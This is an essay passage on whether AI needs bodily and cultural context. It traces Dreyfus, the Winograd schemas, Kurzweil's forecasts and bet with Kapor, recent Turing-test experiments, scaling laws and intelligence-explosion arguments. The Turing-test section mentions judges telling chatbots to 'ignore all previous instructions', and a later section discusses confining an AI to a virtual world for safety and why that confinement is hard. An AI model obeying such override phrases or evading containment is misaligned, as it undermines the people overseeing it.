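A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and training adjusts the strengths until the inputs produce the right outputs. The network has no list of facts about pens and no rules for using them. Dreyfus welcomed this because it suggested that a system can respond sensibly without a theory of what it is responding to. This approach also removes the regress in its original form, because a network doesn't look up a rule to decide which rule applies. It processes a sentence together with its surroundings, and training has shaped the connections so that the relevant parts have more effect on the output.

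Dreyfus pointed out that a database takes longer to find the relevant fact as it grows, whereas people find it more easily the more they know about a situation. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. A network of a given size does the same amount of arithmetic for each word however much it has learned, so learning more does not slow it down.

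Yet Dreyfus expected networks to run into trouble as well, because they have to generalise. A network has to treat new cases as the same type as old ones, but any set of examples fits many types. He tells a story, which may be a legend, about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs it had not been trained on, then failed completely on a new batch. The photographers had taken the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The examples fitted either answer, and people would pick tanks because they know what armies care about.

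Dreyfus argued that if designers build a network to generalise only in sensible ways, the common sense is theirs and won't carry over to other contexts. He found reinforcement learning more promising, because a program learns from the results of its own trial and error and needs no teacher. One such program had learned to play backgammon as well as a good tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. To go much further, such a program would have to cope with situations unlike any in its training and actively look for relevant information, and he saw no way to achieve either with the knowledge of the time. He thought it likely that neural networks were "merely getting [their] deserved chance to fail". He and his brother had earlier written that, to learn from its own experience to generalise as we do, a network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and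 have a humanlike body that could get hurt.

Dreyfus correctly warned that the successes of symbolic AI would not extend. He gave much the same warning about neural networks, on similar evidence, but they went on to generalise far beyond their early successes.

### A test built to require common sense

Lenat collected sentences that seem to need a lot of background knowledge to understand, such as "Mary saw a dog in the window, and she wanted it." Here "it" refers to the dog, but if the sentence ended with "she smashed it" or "she pressed her nose up against it," "it" would refer to the window. Dreyfus replied that we understand such sentences by imagining how we would feel and move in Mary's place, so his explanation depends on the body, which Lenat had left out.

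In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs called Winograd schemas, after an example in Winograd's 1972 thesis. In that example, city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". "They" are the councilmen, but if we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history by people who took part in the challenge, explains the design. The two sentences in a schema differ by only a word or two, and the change reverses what the pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick such as always picking the nearest noun is right half the time. The rules also exclude pairs that word association could solve. For instance, they exclude a pair about a racecar passing a school bus, because "racecar"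 and "fast" often occur together.

At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. The first program to beat chance scored 57.1 percent in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 a system by Kocijan reached 72.5 percent, and by November another group had reached 90.1 percent. The best systems were language models with some further training on similar problems. None had a body, and nobody had given them rules about councils or demonstrators.

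Kocijan and colleagues do not conclude that these systems had common sense. They say Douglas Hofstadter was correct when he warned in 2011 that the test would attract clever brute-force techniques that did nothing for understanding. The designers had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to resolve the pronouns, a machine would have to do the same. A system might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else.

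The schemas are therefore no longer a useful measure of common sense. Other researchers built WinoGrande, a larger and more carefully filtered collection of about 44,000 problems, but Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any set of short questions can measure common sense. They suggest looser tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. They saw little evidence that the language models of the time had consistent common sense, but they wrote before the current models, which routinely do both kinds of task.

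The result is awkward for Dreyfus whichever way we read it. Either the systems picked up the relevant background from text, in which case a machine doesn't need a body to acquire it, or they managed without it on a task where people depend on it. Dreyfus could reply that the lack will show up in some other task, but then, as Papert complained, he would have to say which one.

### The background or its written trace

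In a television debate, Dreyfus and Lenat discussed the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine also had feelings, social skills and a body that moved around in the world, and that she might have needed these to learn from books. Nobody could test this at the time, because everyone who learned from books had a body. Language models have no human body, yet they can explain why a box might be inside a fountain pen in a spy film, or why it is an insult to give an identical gift in return.

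A neural network can probably acquire background knowledge from text because people with bodies and needs wrote it. They described looking for a chair when they were tired, and whispering near both spies and sleeping babies. A network that learns to predict their sentences also learns a good deal about what people find similar or relevant, so it acquires a human background second-hand.

Whether the machine then has the background knowledge or only a trace of it depends partly on what happens inside the network. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, proposes treating a language model's knowledge of meaning as tacit knowledge, in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined. A system can have such knowledge without explicit rules, provided a single inner structure explains a whole family of its responses. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size determine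 whether a trophy fits in a suitcase, a picture on a page or a quart of milk in a bottle. A model that answers each question from a separate memorised pattern has only a trace of what people wrote, but if changing one structure in the network would change all the answers together, the model has something much closer to the knowledge itself. Researchers can look for such structures by experiment, and may find them for some topics and not others.

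This would probably not have satisfied Dreyfus, who saw know-how as a readiness to act in a situation that one cares about. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, thinks Dreyfus's argument still has force, but applies it to predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input. A language model has an easier job than a brain in one respect, because whoever wrote the text has already chosen what was worth mentioning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* presents the frame problem to language models as written prompts, so the writer has made that choice there too, whereas Dennett's robot had to find out for itself that the bomb mattered and the colour of the walls didn't.

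A machine can therefore learn background knowledge from text only where people have written enough to reveal it. Work with no written record is a separate problem. Programming, which matters a great deal for Good's loop, is among the best-documented kinds of work.

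## Does growth in computing power imply growth in intelligence?

Neural networks existed for decades before computers became fast enough for them to learn much from text. They then began to pick up the background knowledge that Dreyfus thought they would lack. This seems to support Ray Kurzweil, who based his forecasts on the falling price of computing, though the faster computers may have mattered mainly because they let machines absorb what people had already worked out and written down.

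### From a piece of retina to 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil checks his estimate of the brain's computing power in several ways. The part of the retina that processes images contains about 0.02 grams of neurons, and the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the same job. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so a computer would need roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match it. Simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum led to figures of 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settles on 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

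In 2005, a thousand dollars bought just over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil projected that the same sum would buy 10¹⁶ by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and other shortcuts. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, so he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the date of 2045. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, perform 10²⁶ calculations per second in total. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars should buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world should be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, so the computers built in one year would match all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars should buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would come to 10³⁵, a billion times the total for all human brains.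 Kurzweil concludes that the intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

AI Impacts finds several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He doesn't explain why the Singularity should come when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than in the early 2030s, when they match it. He also argues that software will develop fast but gives no timeline for its progress, so he doesn't show that it will be ready when the hardware is.

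Disputing the estimate of the brain's computing power makes as little difference here as it did to Kurzweil's 2001 dates. By his reckoning, even an estimate that was too low by a factor of a billion would delay the Singularity by only about twenty-one years. The weak step in his argument is drawing a conclusion about intelligence from a calculation of operations per second.

An example from Kurzweil's own book shows the difference between computing power and intelligence. The atoms in a one-kilogram stone change state about 10⁴² times per second, and he counts these changes as calculations. By that count, the stone performs 10²⁶ times as many calculations per second as a brain, but it does no useful computing because the changes aren't organised in a useful way. Kurzweil knows this, but his forecast still needs a separate argument that the right organisation will be developed by the time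 he predicts.

### Pinker, Lanier and Hofstadter

The psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He saw no reason at all to expect a Singularity, and compared it to the domed cities and jet packs that futurists had promised when he was a child. A faster computer running a payroll program produces the same payslips sooner. Extra speed is of little use without a program that turns it into better answers.

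The history of supercomputers partly supports him, because faster hardware was not enough by itself. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, about when Kurzweil had predicted, but nobody had a program for it that could hold an ordinary conversation. However, Kurzweil had allowed about ten more years for software, and fluent language models did appear about ten years later.

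Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, doubted that software would catch up with hardware. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he argued that large programs become "unwieldy" and "brittle", and that badly made software wastes much of what faster chips provide. He accused Kurzweil and others of relying on a software "deus ex machina". Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, similarly doubted that brain science would speed up as Kurzweil expected. A LessWrong forum review of Kurzweil's book says he seems to have cherry-picked his trends, since many technologies have not grown exponentially.

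The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had more mixed feelings. In a 2007 interview he compared books like Kurzweil's to good food blended with dog excrement so thoroughly that nobody can separate the two. He had long thought human-level AI was very remote because he believed it would require a deep understanding of how minds work, but he also dreaded the possibility that something much cruder would be enough. In 2023 he said that language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse, and that AI might soon eclipse people. One critic's change of mind is evidence that AI needed less insight into the mind than a leading expert had expected, though it doesn't settle the argument.

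### Kurzweil on software and holism

Kurzweil first answered Lanier in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), and repeated much of the answer in the "Response to Critics" chapter of his 2005 book. He says that software does improve. In 1985, a speech-recognition program cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. By 2000, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. He says algorithms had also become more efficient. For one standard type of equation, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985, independently of any improvement in hardware.

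These examples show that software improves too, but Kurzweil's other figures are less helpful to his argument. He estimates that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year. Over 24 years, programmers would become 16 times as productive, while a dollar would buy nearly 17 million times as much computing power. If people had to write an intelligent program by hand, the slow growth in their productivity would limit the rate of progress.

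Kurzweil's solution is to let the machine learn. He estimates that the human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression. That is about a million times too little to describe the connections in an adult brain, so the genome must instead specify a way of growing and learning. The connections start out largely random and become organised as a child interacts with the world. Engineers would only have to reproduce the learning system, and Kurzweil expected them to find out how it works by scanning brains.

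This is his best answer, and he was half right. The program that trains a language model is short compared with what the model learns. But researchers did not get it by scanning brains, so the software came from a method his forecast had not relied on. The argument also supports much of the context critique, because if so little of an adult mind is in the genome, most of its useful content has to come from experience. A learning system with nothing to learn from would stay close to random.

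Kurzweil's reply on holism responds to Michael Denton, a biologist at the University of Otago. Denton argued that machines could never have the powers of living things, because the parts of an organism shape one another and exist only within the whole, whereas engineers assemble machines from separate modules. In the "Response to Critics" chapter, Kurzweil agrees that most machines of the time were modular but denies that they have to be. He had worked with genetic algorithms, which improve a design by random variation and selection. They made many small changes throughout the design at once, and the results looked as strange and irregular as the proteins Denton described. Kurzweil adds that biology is not wholly holistic either, since researchers had already modelled several dozen regions of the brain one at a time.

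Neural networks have borne Kurzweil out. Nobody assembles a language model's knowledge module by module, and a single fact may depend on many connections. But Denton's objection concerns how the parts of a system relate to each other. A machine could be as holistic inside as a brain and still need a library, a laboratory and colleagues. Kurzweil's reply answers Denton's objection, but not the argument that these outside resources grow more slowly than computing power.

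In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates. He attributes the success of neural networks, an old idea, largely to cheap computing. He also lists what AI still lacked, mainly memory for context, common sense and social skill, and expects more computing, more data and better algorithms to supply it. All three are gaps in context. Kurzweil and his critics therefore agree to a surprising extent about what was missing, but disagree about whether these improvements will provide it.

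### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site for public predictions run by the Long Now Foundation. The money goes to charity, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) made a short version of the context critique. He argued that people have bodies, deal constantly with their surroundings, and have feelings that limit what they can think. A computer has none of this, so a clever judge in a Turing test could identify it by asking about the things that matter most to people. Kurzweil wanted the machine to get its knowledge by reading scanned books, but Kapor replied that people learn mainly by experience, and that most of what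 they learn this way is tacit and "never written down". He thought a machine that had read a whole library would resemble an idiot savant, and that the gaps in its knowledge would show the judge it was a machine.

Kurzweil's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) calls this Kapor's most compelling point and agrees that most experience is not book learning. Kurzweil answers that machines will also have bodies, real or virtual, and will learn by dealing with people directly and by watching huge numbers of people interact online. He also argues that the test is harder for a machine than for a person, because the machine has to defend an invented life story. Even people find that difficult, so he thinks a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass.

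The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) make the test far longer than usual. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral member, or their stand-ins, chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each human contestant, so one trial includes 24 hours of interviews. The computer and the human contestants may all lie about their lives. The human contestants may not use any machine intelligence, such as a chatbot, for help.

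The computer has to pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. For example, a computer with ranks of 3, 3 and 1 has a median of 3, so it passes the second test if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or less.

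Kurzweil has held to these terms even when it was against his interest. In 2014 contest organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014), he did not claim the win. The Daily Dot quotes his objection that a five-minute chat is very likely to fool naive judges.

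### Machines that pass for people

The best-known recent experiment also used five-minute chats. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of its games when it was told to act as a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same persona, in 56 percent.

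Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games. That was not significantly better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23 percent. Sixty years of growth in computing thus made no clear difference on this test unless the model had instructions on whom to imitate. Those instructions got GPT-4.5 to use knowledge of slang and shyness that it already had.

Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose a machine. In this experiment, such questions were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Judges did best when they made strange remarks or tried tricks such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions.

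A longer test had the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit and kept the players in separate rooms at a university in New Zealand. Judges took 14 minutes on average and identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The extra time may not explain this result, because the model was GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and it was instructed to answer in formal language. Judges were also not significantly more accurate in longer games. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a fifteen-minute repeat of the five-minute test, in which GPT-5 with a persona still did slightly better than its human rivals.

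The longest games, played in Finland in May 2026, lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They let the model write its own instructions. In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, about what guessing would produce. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, which misled them more often than it helped. Questions about memories, feelings and tastes worked a little better than chance, which gives Kapor's view some support.

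| Test | Model | Time | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Fifteen-minute repeat | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | no limit, average 14 minutes | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |
| Kapor and Kurzweil's bet | any computer | 2 hours with each candidate | at most 1 of 3, for the machine to pass |

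The interviews in these experiments were all much shorter than the bet's two hours. Even the Finnish judges asked only about five questions each, partly because every participant also had to answer questions. Kapor also helps choose the bet's judges, and will presumably want people who know how to catch a language model. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test in which a model posed as a rock climber. Its slang and facts were right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing, so a judge who climbs might expose such a model in a two-hour interview.

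The scoring is more lenient than the interviews. If the judges cannot tell the candidates apart and each picks one of the four at random as the machine, each judge will miss the machine three times out of four. The chance that at least two judges miss it is then 27/32, or about 84 percent. The machine would also pass the ranking test at least half the time. The combined forecast on Metaculus for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) has stood at 85 percent. That estimate seems reasonable, since the best models are already well ahead of those in the experiments and three years remain.

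Language models have already weakened Kapor's general claim. He thought it extremely difficult even to imagine how a computer without a body or feelings could pass for a person, but these models now do so routinely in short conversations. They learned to do this mostly from text, as Kurzweil had said they could. Kapor was right that much of human experience is tacit, but he underestimated how much of it people reveal when they write about other things.

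### What the success of scaling shows

The case for computing power has become much stronger since 2005. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that exploit more computing had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. Language models soon became the most striking example.

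In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's error, meaning how badly it predicts the next piece of text, changes with the computing used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about 11 percent, provided that the network and the supply of text grew as well. If the trend continued, a billion times as much computing would reduce the error to a little over a third of its starting value. Error is not a measure of intelligence, since small reductions in it can bring large new abilities, but the result gives no support to the idea that a billion times the computing means a billion times the intelligence.

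The condition about text is important. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two language models that had used about the same amount of computing in training. Gopher had 280 billion adjustable connections and had learned from 300 billion word fragments. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but had learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. They summed up their results in a formula:

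error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the size of the network, D is the amount of text, and the other letters are constants, including E, the error that no model can avoid. If developers spend all their extra computing power on a larger network, the middle term shrinks towards zero, but the last term doesn't change, because only more text can reduce it.

Companies usually increased the computing, network size, training text and human feedback together from one generation of models to the next, so we can't tell from the improvement what computing does by itself. Lanier now describes language models as a form of social collaboration, because their output combines the work of the many people who wrote the text. He is right about where much of their ability comes from, but his description leaves out the computing needed to extract it. The web already held an enormous amount of writing in 2005, but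 nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the computers of the time. Computing was the scarcest input, and Kurzweil was right to expect a great deal from making it cheap.

Extending the same curve to 2045 is riskier. The trend comes from a period when developers could use each increase in computing to train programs on a large stock of human writing that they had not yet used. People produce new writing far more slowly than factories produce chips, and it records only what somebody has already found out. Developers have responded by using more of their computing for trial and error, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. AlphaGo Zero had shown that a program can become very strong at Go this way, but a computer can determine who has won a game of Go from the rules alone, and it can't determine whether a new drug works that way.

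## Could an AI closed off from the world keep making itself more intelligent?

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers's argument for the Singularity, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen claimed that an AI's self-improvement stalls in a closed system, where it gets no new information from outside. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without such information, but Heylighen's claim is about intelligence in general. He does expect an intelligence far beyond any human's, though he thinks it will be a network of people and machines.

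### The brain in the vat

The title refers to a thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and sends it signals from a computer. Chalmers had discussed a similar setup as a safety measure, in which developers could confine a new AI to a virtual world so that it couldn't leak into the real one. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal issue containing the reply, Heylighen thinks such an AI would be far less capable. He doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years.

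This objection rests on a different idea of intelligence. Chalmers treats intelligence as a capacity that a system has more or less of, while Heylighen treats it as continuous adjustment to an environment. A cyclist, for example, stays upright by making small corrections, each in response to a lean caused by the last correction or a gust of wind. A cyclist who planned every movement in advance and then rode with closed eyes would soon fall off, however good the plan.

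Cycling fits this account better than some other activities, such as mathematics. A mathematician can work on a proof for a week without outside feedback, as long as each step follows from the one before, but a doctor who treated a patient for a week without checking the effects would be dangerous.

Heylighen's other main point is that a system needs values, meaning some standard of better and worse, to tell whether a change to itself is an improvement. Heylighen says people get their values from evolution and experience. Animals that felt no hunger or pain tended to die young, and a child learns from experience that hot stoves burn and that some jokes annoy people. An AI closed off from the world has neither kind of history, so it might write a thousand variants of its own code and have no way to tell which is the most intelligent.

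Designers can supply a standard from outside, such as speed or a test score, but the AI then improves only at what that standard measures. If the test is a thousand exam questions, the process has no further target once a successor answers them all correctly, and somebody has to write harder ones.

### When repeated improvement stalls

Heylighen illustrates the stalling with arithmetic. If we enter 100 into a calculator and keep pressing the square root key, we get 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, ever closer to 1. An operation that works only on its own last result can settle at a fixed value. Starting from 0.01 looks more like improvement, because the numbers rise to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, but they never get past 1.

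His second example is an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Suppose someone runs it on its own code. The first pass makes it 2 times as fast, the second a further 1.3 times and the third only 1.1 times, for a total of 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 2.86. If the extra gain keeps shrinking by about two thirds with every pass, the program will never be much more than three times as fast as the original. Shrinking gains are realistic because an optimiser removes waste, and a program contains a limited amount of it. A faster optimiser also uses the same tricks as before, so it mostly finds the same waste sooner.

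But the square roots converge because of the function Heylighen chose. Taking a square root halves a number's logarithm, so repeating it brings the logarithm toward zero and the number toward 1. Multiplying by 1.1 adds the same amount to the logarithm every time, so the number grows without limit, even though this process also takes no outside input. The table starts four such processes at 100. In the fourth column, each generation adds 100.

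| Generation | Square root | Optimiser | Add 100 | Multiply by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 260 | 300 | 121 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 286 | 400 | 133 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 296 | 500 | 146 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 299 | 600 | 161 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 300 | 5,100 | 11,739 |

Adding 100 gives gains of 2 times, 1.5 times, 1.33 times and so on. These gains shrink, as the optimiser's do, but the total grows without limit. So if the first few generations of self-improving AI bring smaller and smaller gains, we still can't tell whether the process will stop. Multiplying by 1.1 starts more slowly than either and overtakes the optimiser in the twelfth generation. Heylighen's examples therefore show that a closed system can stall, but not that it must, and we would need to know something about AI design to tell which column it resembles.

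The AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected in the same symposium that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument already rules this out because it assumes a minimum gain, δ, in each generation. He admits that a critic can still doubt whether every generation will achieve this minimum, because that depends on his proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the thesis.

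Chalmers is optimistic because he thinks a more intelligent system would come up with new methods, whereas the optimiser keeps repeating one. He calls this "hill-leaping". A walker who only ever goes uphill gets stuck on top of the nearest hill, but one who can leap across the valley may land on a higher one. For example, sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. An optimiser can make each comparison faster, but a better sorting method needs only about 20 million, and a programmer can discover it without learning anything new about the world. So at least some leaps are possible inside a closed system. Chalmers acknowledges that he has no proof that they continue all the way to superintelligence.

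He also reports a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. In it, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain may limit the gains. A defender of Good's loop has to explain why machine design is different. The obvious difference is that a designer can make the machine bigger, whereas a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain, but a bigger machine needs more chips, which come from outside the closed system.

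### What Chalmers's answer costs

In a brief reply to Heylighen, Chalmers says that if a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, AI "can simply build them in". Developers could give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. The argument for an intelligence explosion would then apply to the whole embedded system. Chalmers treats values the same way. Heylighen expects an AI to lack values only because he thinks they require a rich environment, so the worry doesn't arise for an AI that has one.

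This is enough to answer the claim that the need for context makes superintelligence impossible. Chalmers's premises never required an isolated AI. Awret notes that Chalmers's original article even considered brains in a rapidly improving environment as one route to greater intelligence, which is close to Heylighen's view. But this answer abandons the idea of a closed system. It also makes confining an AI to a virtual world less attractive as a safety measure, because an AI that learns from rich contact with the world is hard to isolate from it.

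Chalmers concedes that simulating the surroundings may take "more resources" than simulating a brain alone. In reply to another critic, he estimates that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows a second century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for "embodiment and environmental interactions". He calls these guesses "seat-of-the-pants", and language models have since acquired a lot of human background without anybody simulating a body. Still, his argument depends little on speed, since an extra century hardly affects a claim about superintelligence within centuries. The same delay would contradict any forecast of a fast take-off.

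The speed of improvement also depends on whether an AI must acquire its context once or again in every generation. Acquiring it once only delays the start, but repeating this in every generation limits the pace of the whole process, just as the six months in a chip factory would limit a speed explosion. If each successor needs a year of experience before anyone can tell whether it is better, ten generations take at least ten years, however fast the designers become. The process would be much faster if each successor could inherit its predecessor's experience and be tested in a few days.

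Chalmers's two ways of supplying an environment, robots and simulations, both have drawbacks. A robot moves at the speed of the physical world. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, the two seconds it takes to pour a liquid into a flask would be like half an hour of waiting. A simulation can run as fast as the AI does, but it has the same limit as Vinge's what-if experiments. An AI could learn to walk in a simulation, but it probably couldn't discover that an untested drug damages the liver. Developers can run a thousand robots at once and pool what they learn. This helps a great deal with learning to handle flasks, but it does very little to speed up an experiment that has to last a year.

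Chalmers also argues from speed and numbers. Even if no algorithm were much better than the human brain, he says, there could be a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us. But the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants for making bomb-grade uranium and plutonium. A being that did all the physicists' thinking in a second would still have needed the measurements they relied on, and would then have had to wait years for the plutonium.

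### The Global Brain

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to come from the Global Brain, "the distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" as they interact over the internet. He compares it to the nervous system of a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. When a road floods, for example, drivers slow down, their phones transmit their lower speed, and a mapping service reroutes thousands of other cars. Nobody needs to understand the whole network. Unlike a brain in a vat, it keeps receiving information from every place where it has a member.

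*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes a loop that could drive such a network. A society that models its environment better can also change it more effectively, and those changes create new problems that require better models. Farming, for instance, let people settle, and settlements needed food stores, waste disposal and weather forecasts. Heylighen's optimiser runs out of waste to remove, but this loop keeps creating new problems to solve. Veitas and Weinbaum use the term "intelligence expansion" to cover both slow growth and an explosion like Good's. They also warn that models can lag behind the changes they cause, as in financial markets, which makes the whole system unstable.

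In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) turns the idea into an explicit argument. She starts from "hyperintelligent" AI, which includes superintelligent systems and savants that far surpass people at some things and fail at others. She then assumes that one or more of these systems will spread across the internet and work with the leading apps and search engines. People become nodes that send information to the system and receive information from it, and they need only a phone to do so. She concludes that these people are part of a global brain, and thinks this is either true already or will be within several years.

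Schneider denies that superintelligence requires a machine with the same abilities as a normal human. Today's chatbots can write ten pages in seconds, so they would have to get worse at some things to match us. This removes one obstacle to the Singularity hypothesis, but she concludes only that people will be parts of a larger system. We can't infer from that how fast the system will improve.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that cultural development already makes whole communities more intelligent. Chalmers saw little reason to expect it to produce, within centuries, a gain as large as the gap between a mouse and a human. A Global Brain that has to wait for people to read, decide and agree would have the same problem with speed. It could go much faster if machines did most of the reading and deciding, but it would then closely resemble the machine-driven explosion that Heylighen meant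 to replace.

### An explosion without a single mind

The most prominent recent version comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers in a Google team. Their essay in *Science*, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calls the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as those that came with language and writing, were changes in how minds worked together. They expect the next to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

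An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city". They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues think large numbers of agents will need such roles too. They fear that the idea of a single superintelligence leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

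But Good's loop doesn't require a single mind. If a hundred thousand agents together designed better agents, that would also be an intelligence explosion, and it could be very fast because an agent can copy itself in minutes. Evans and colleagues write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", so they reject the familiar picture of a single mind improving itself more than they reject the Singularity hypothesis.

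### The society inside the model

Their main experimental evidence comes from a study that two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models without this training. They then used another language model to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in the chains of reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

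The reasoning models' output read much more like a conversation among several people. Questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's output than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and shifts of perspective appeared 21 points more often. The comparison controls for text length, so these differences aren't merely due to longer output. On a difficult chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's output included objections to its own assumptions ("But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene"), while DeepSeek-V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

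To test whether the conversational style helps, the researchers altered a smaller model's internal activity while it played 1,024 rounds of the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers had found a pattern of activity that occurs with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern also helped, but far less.

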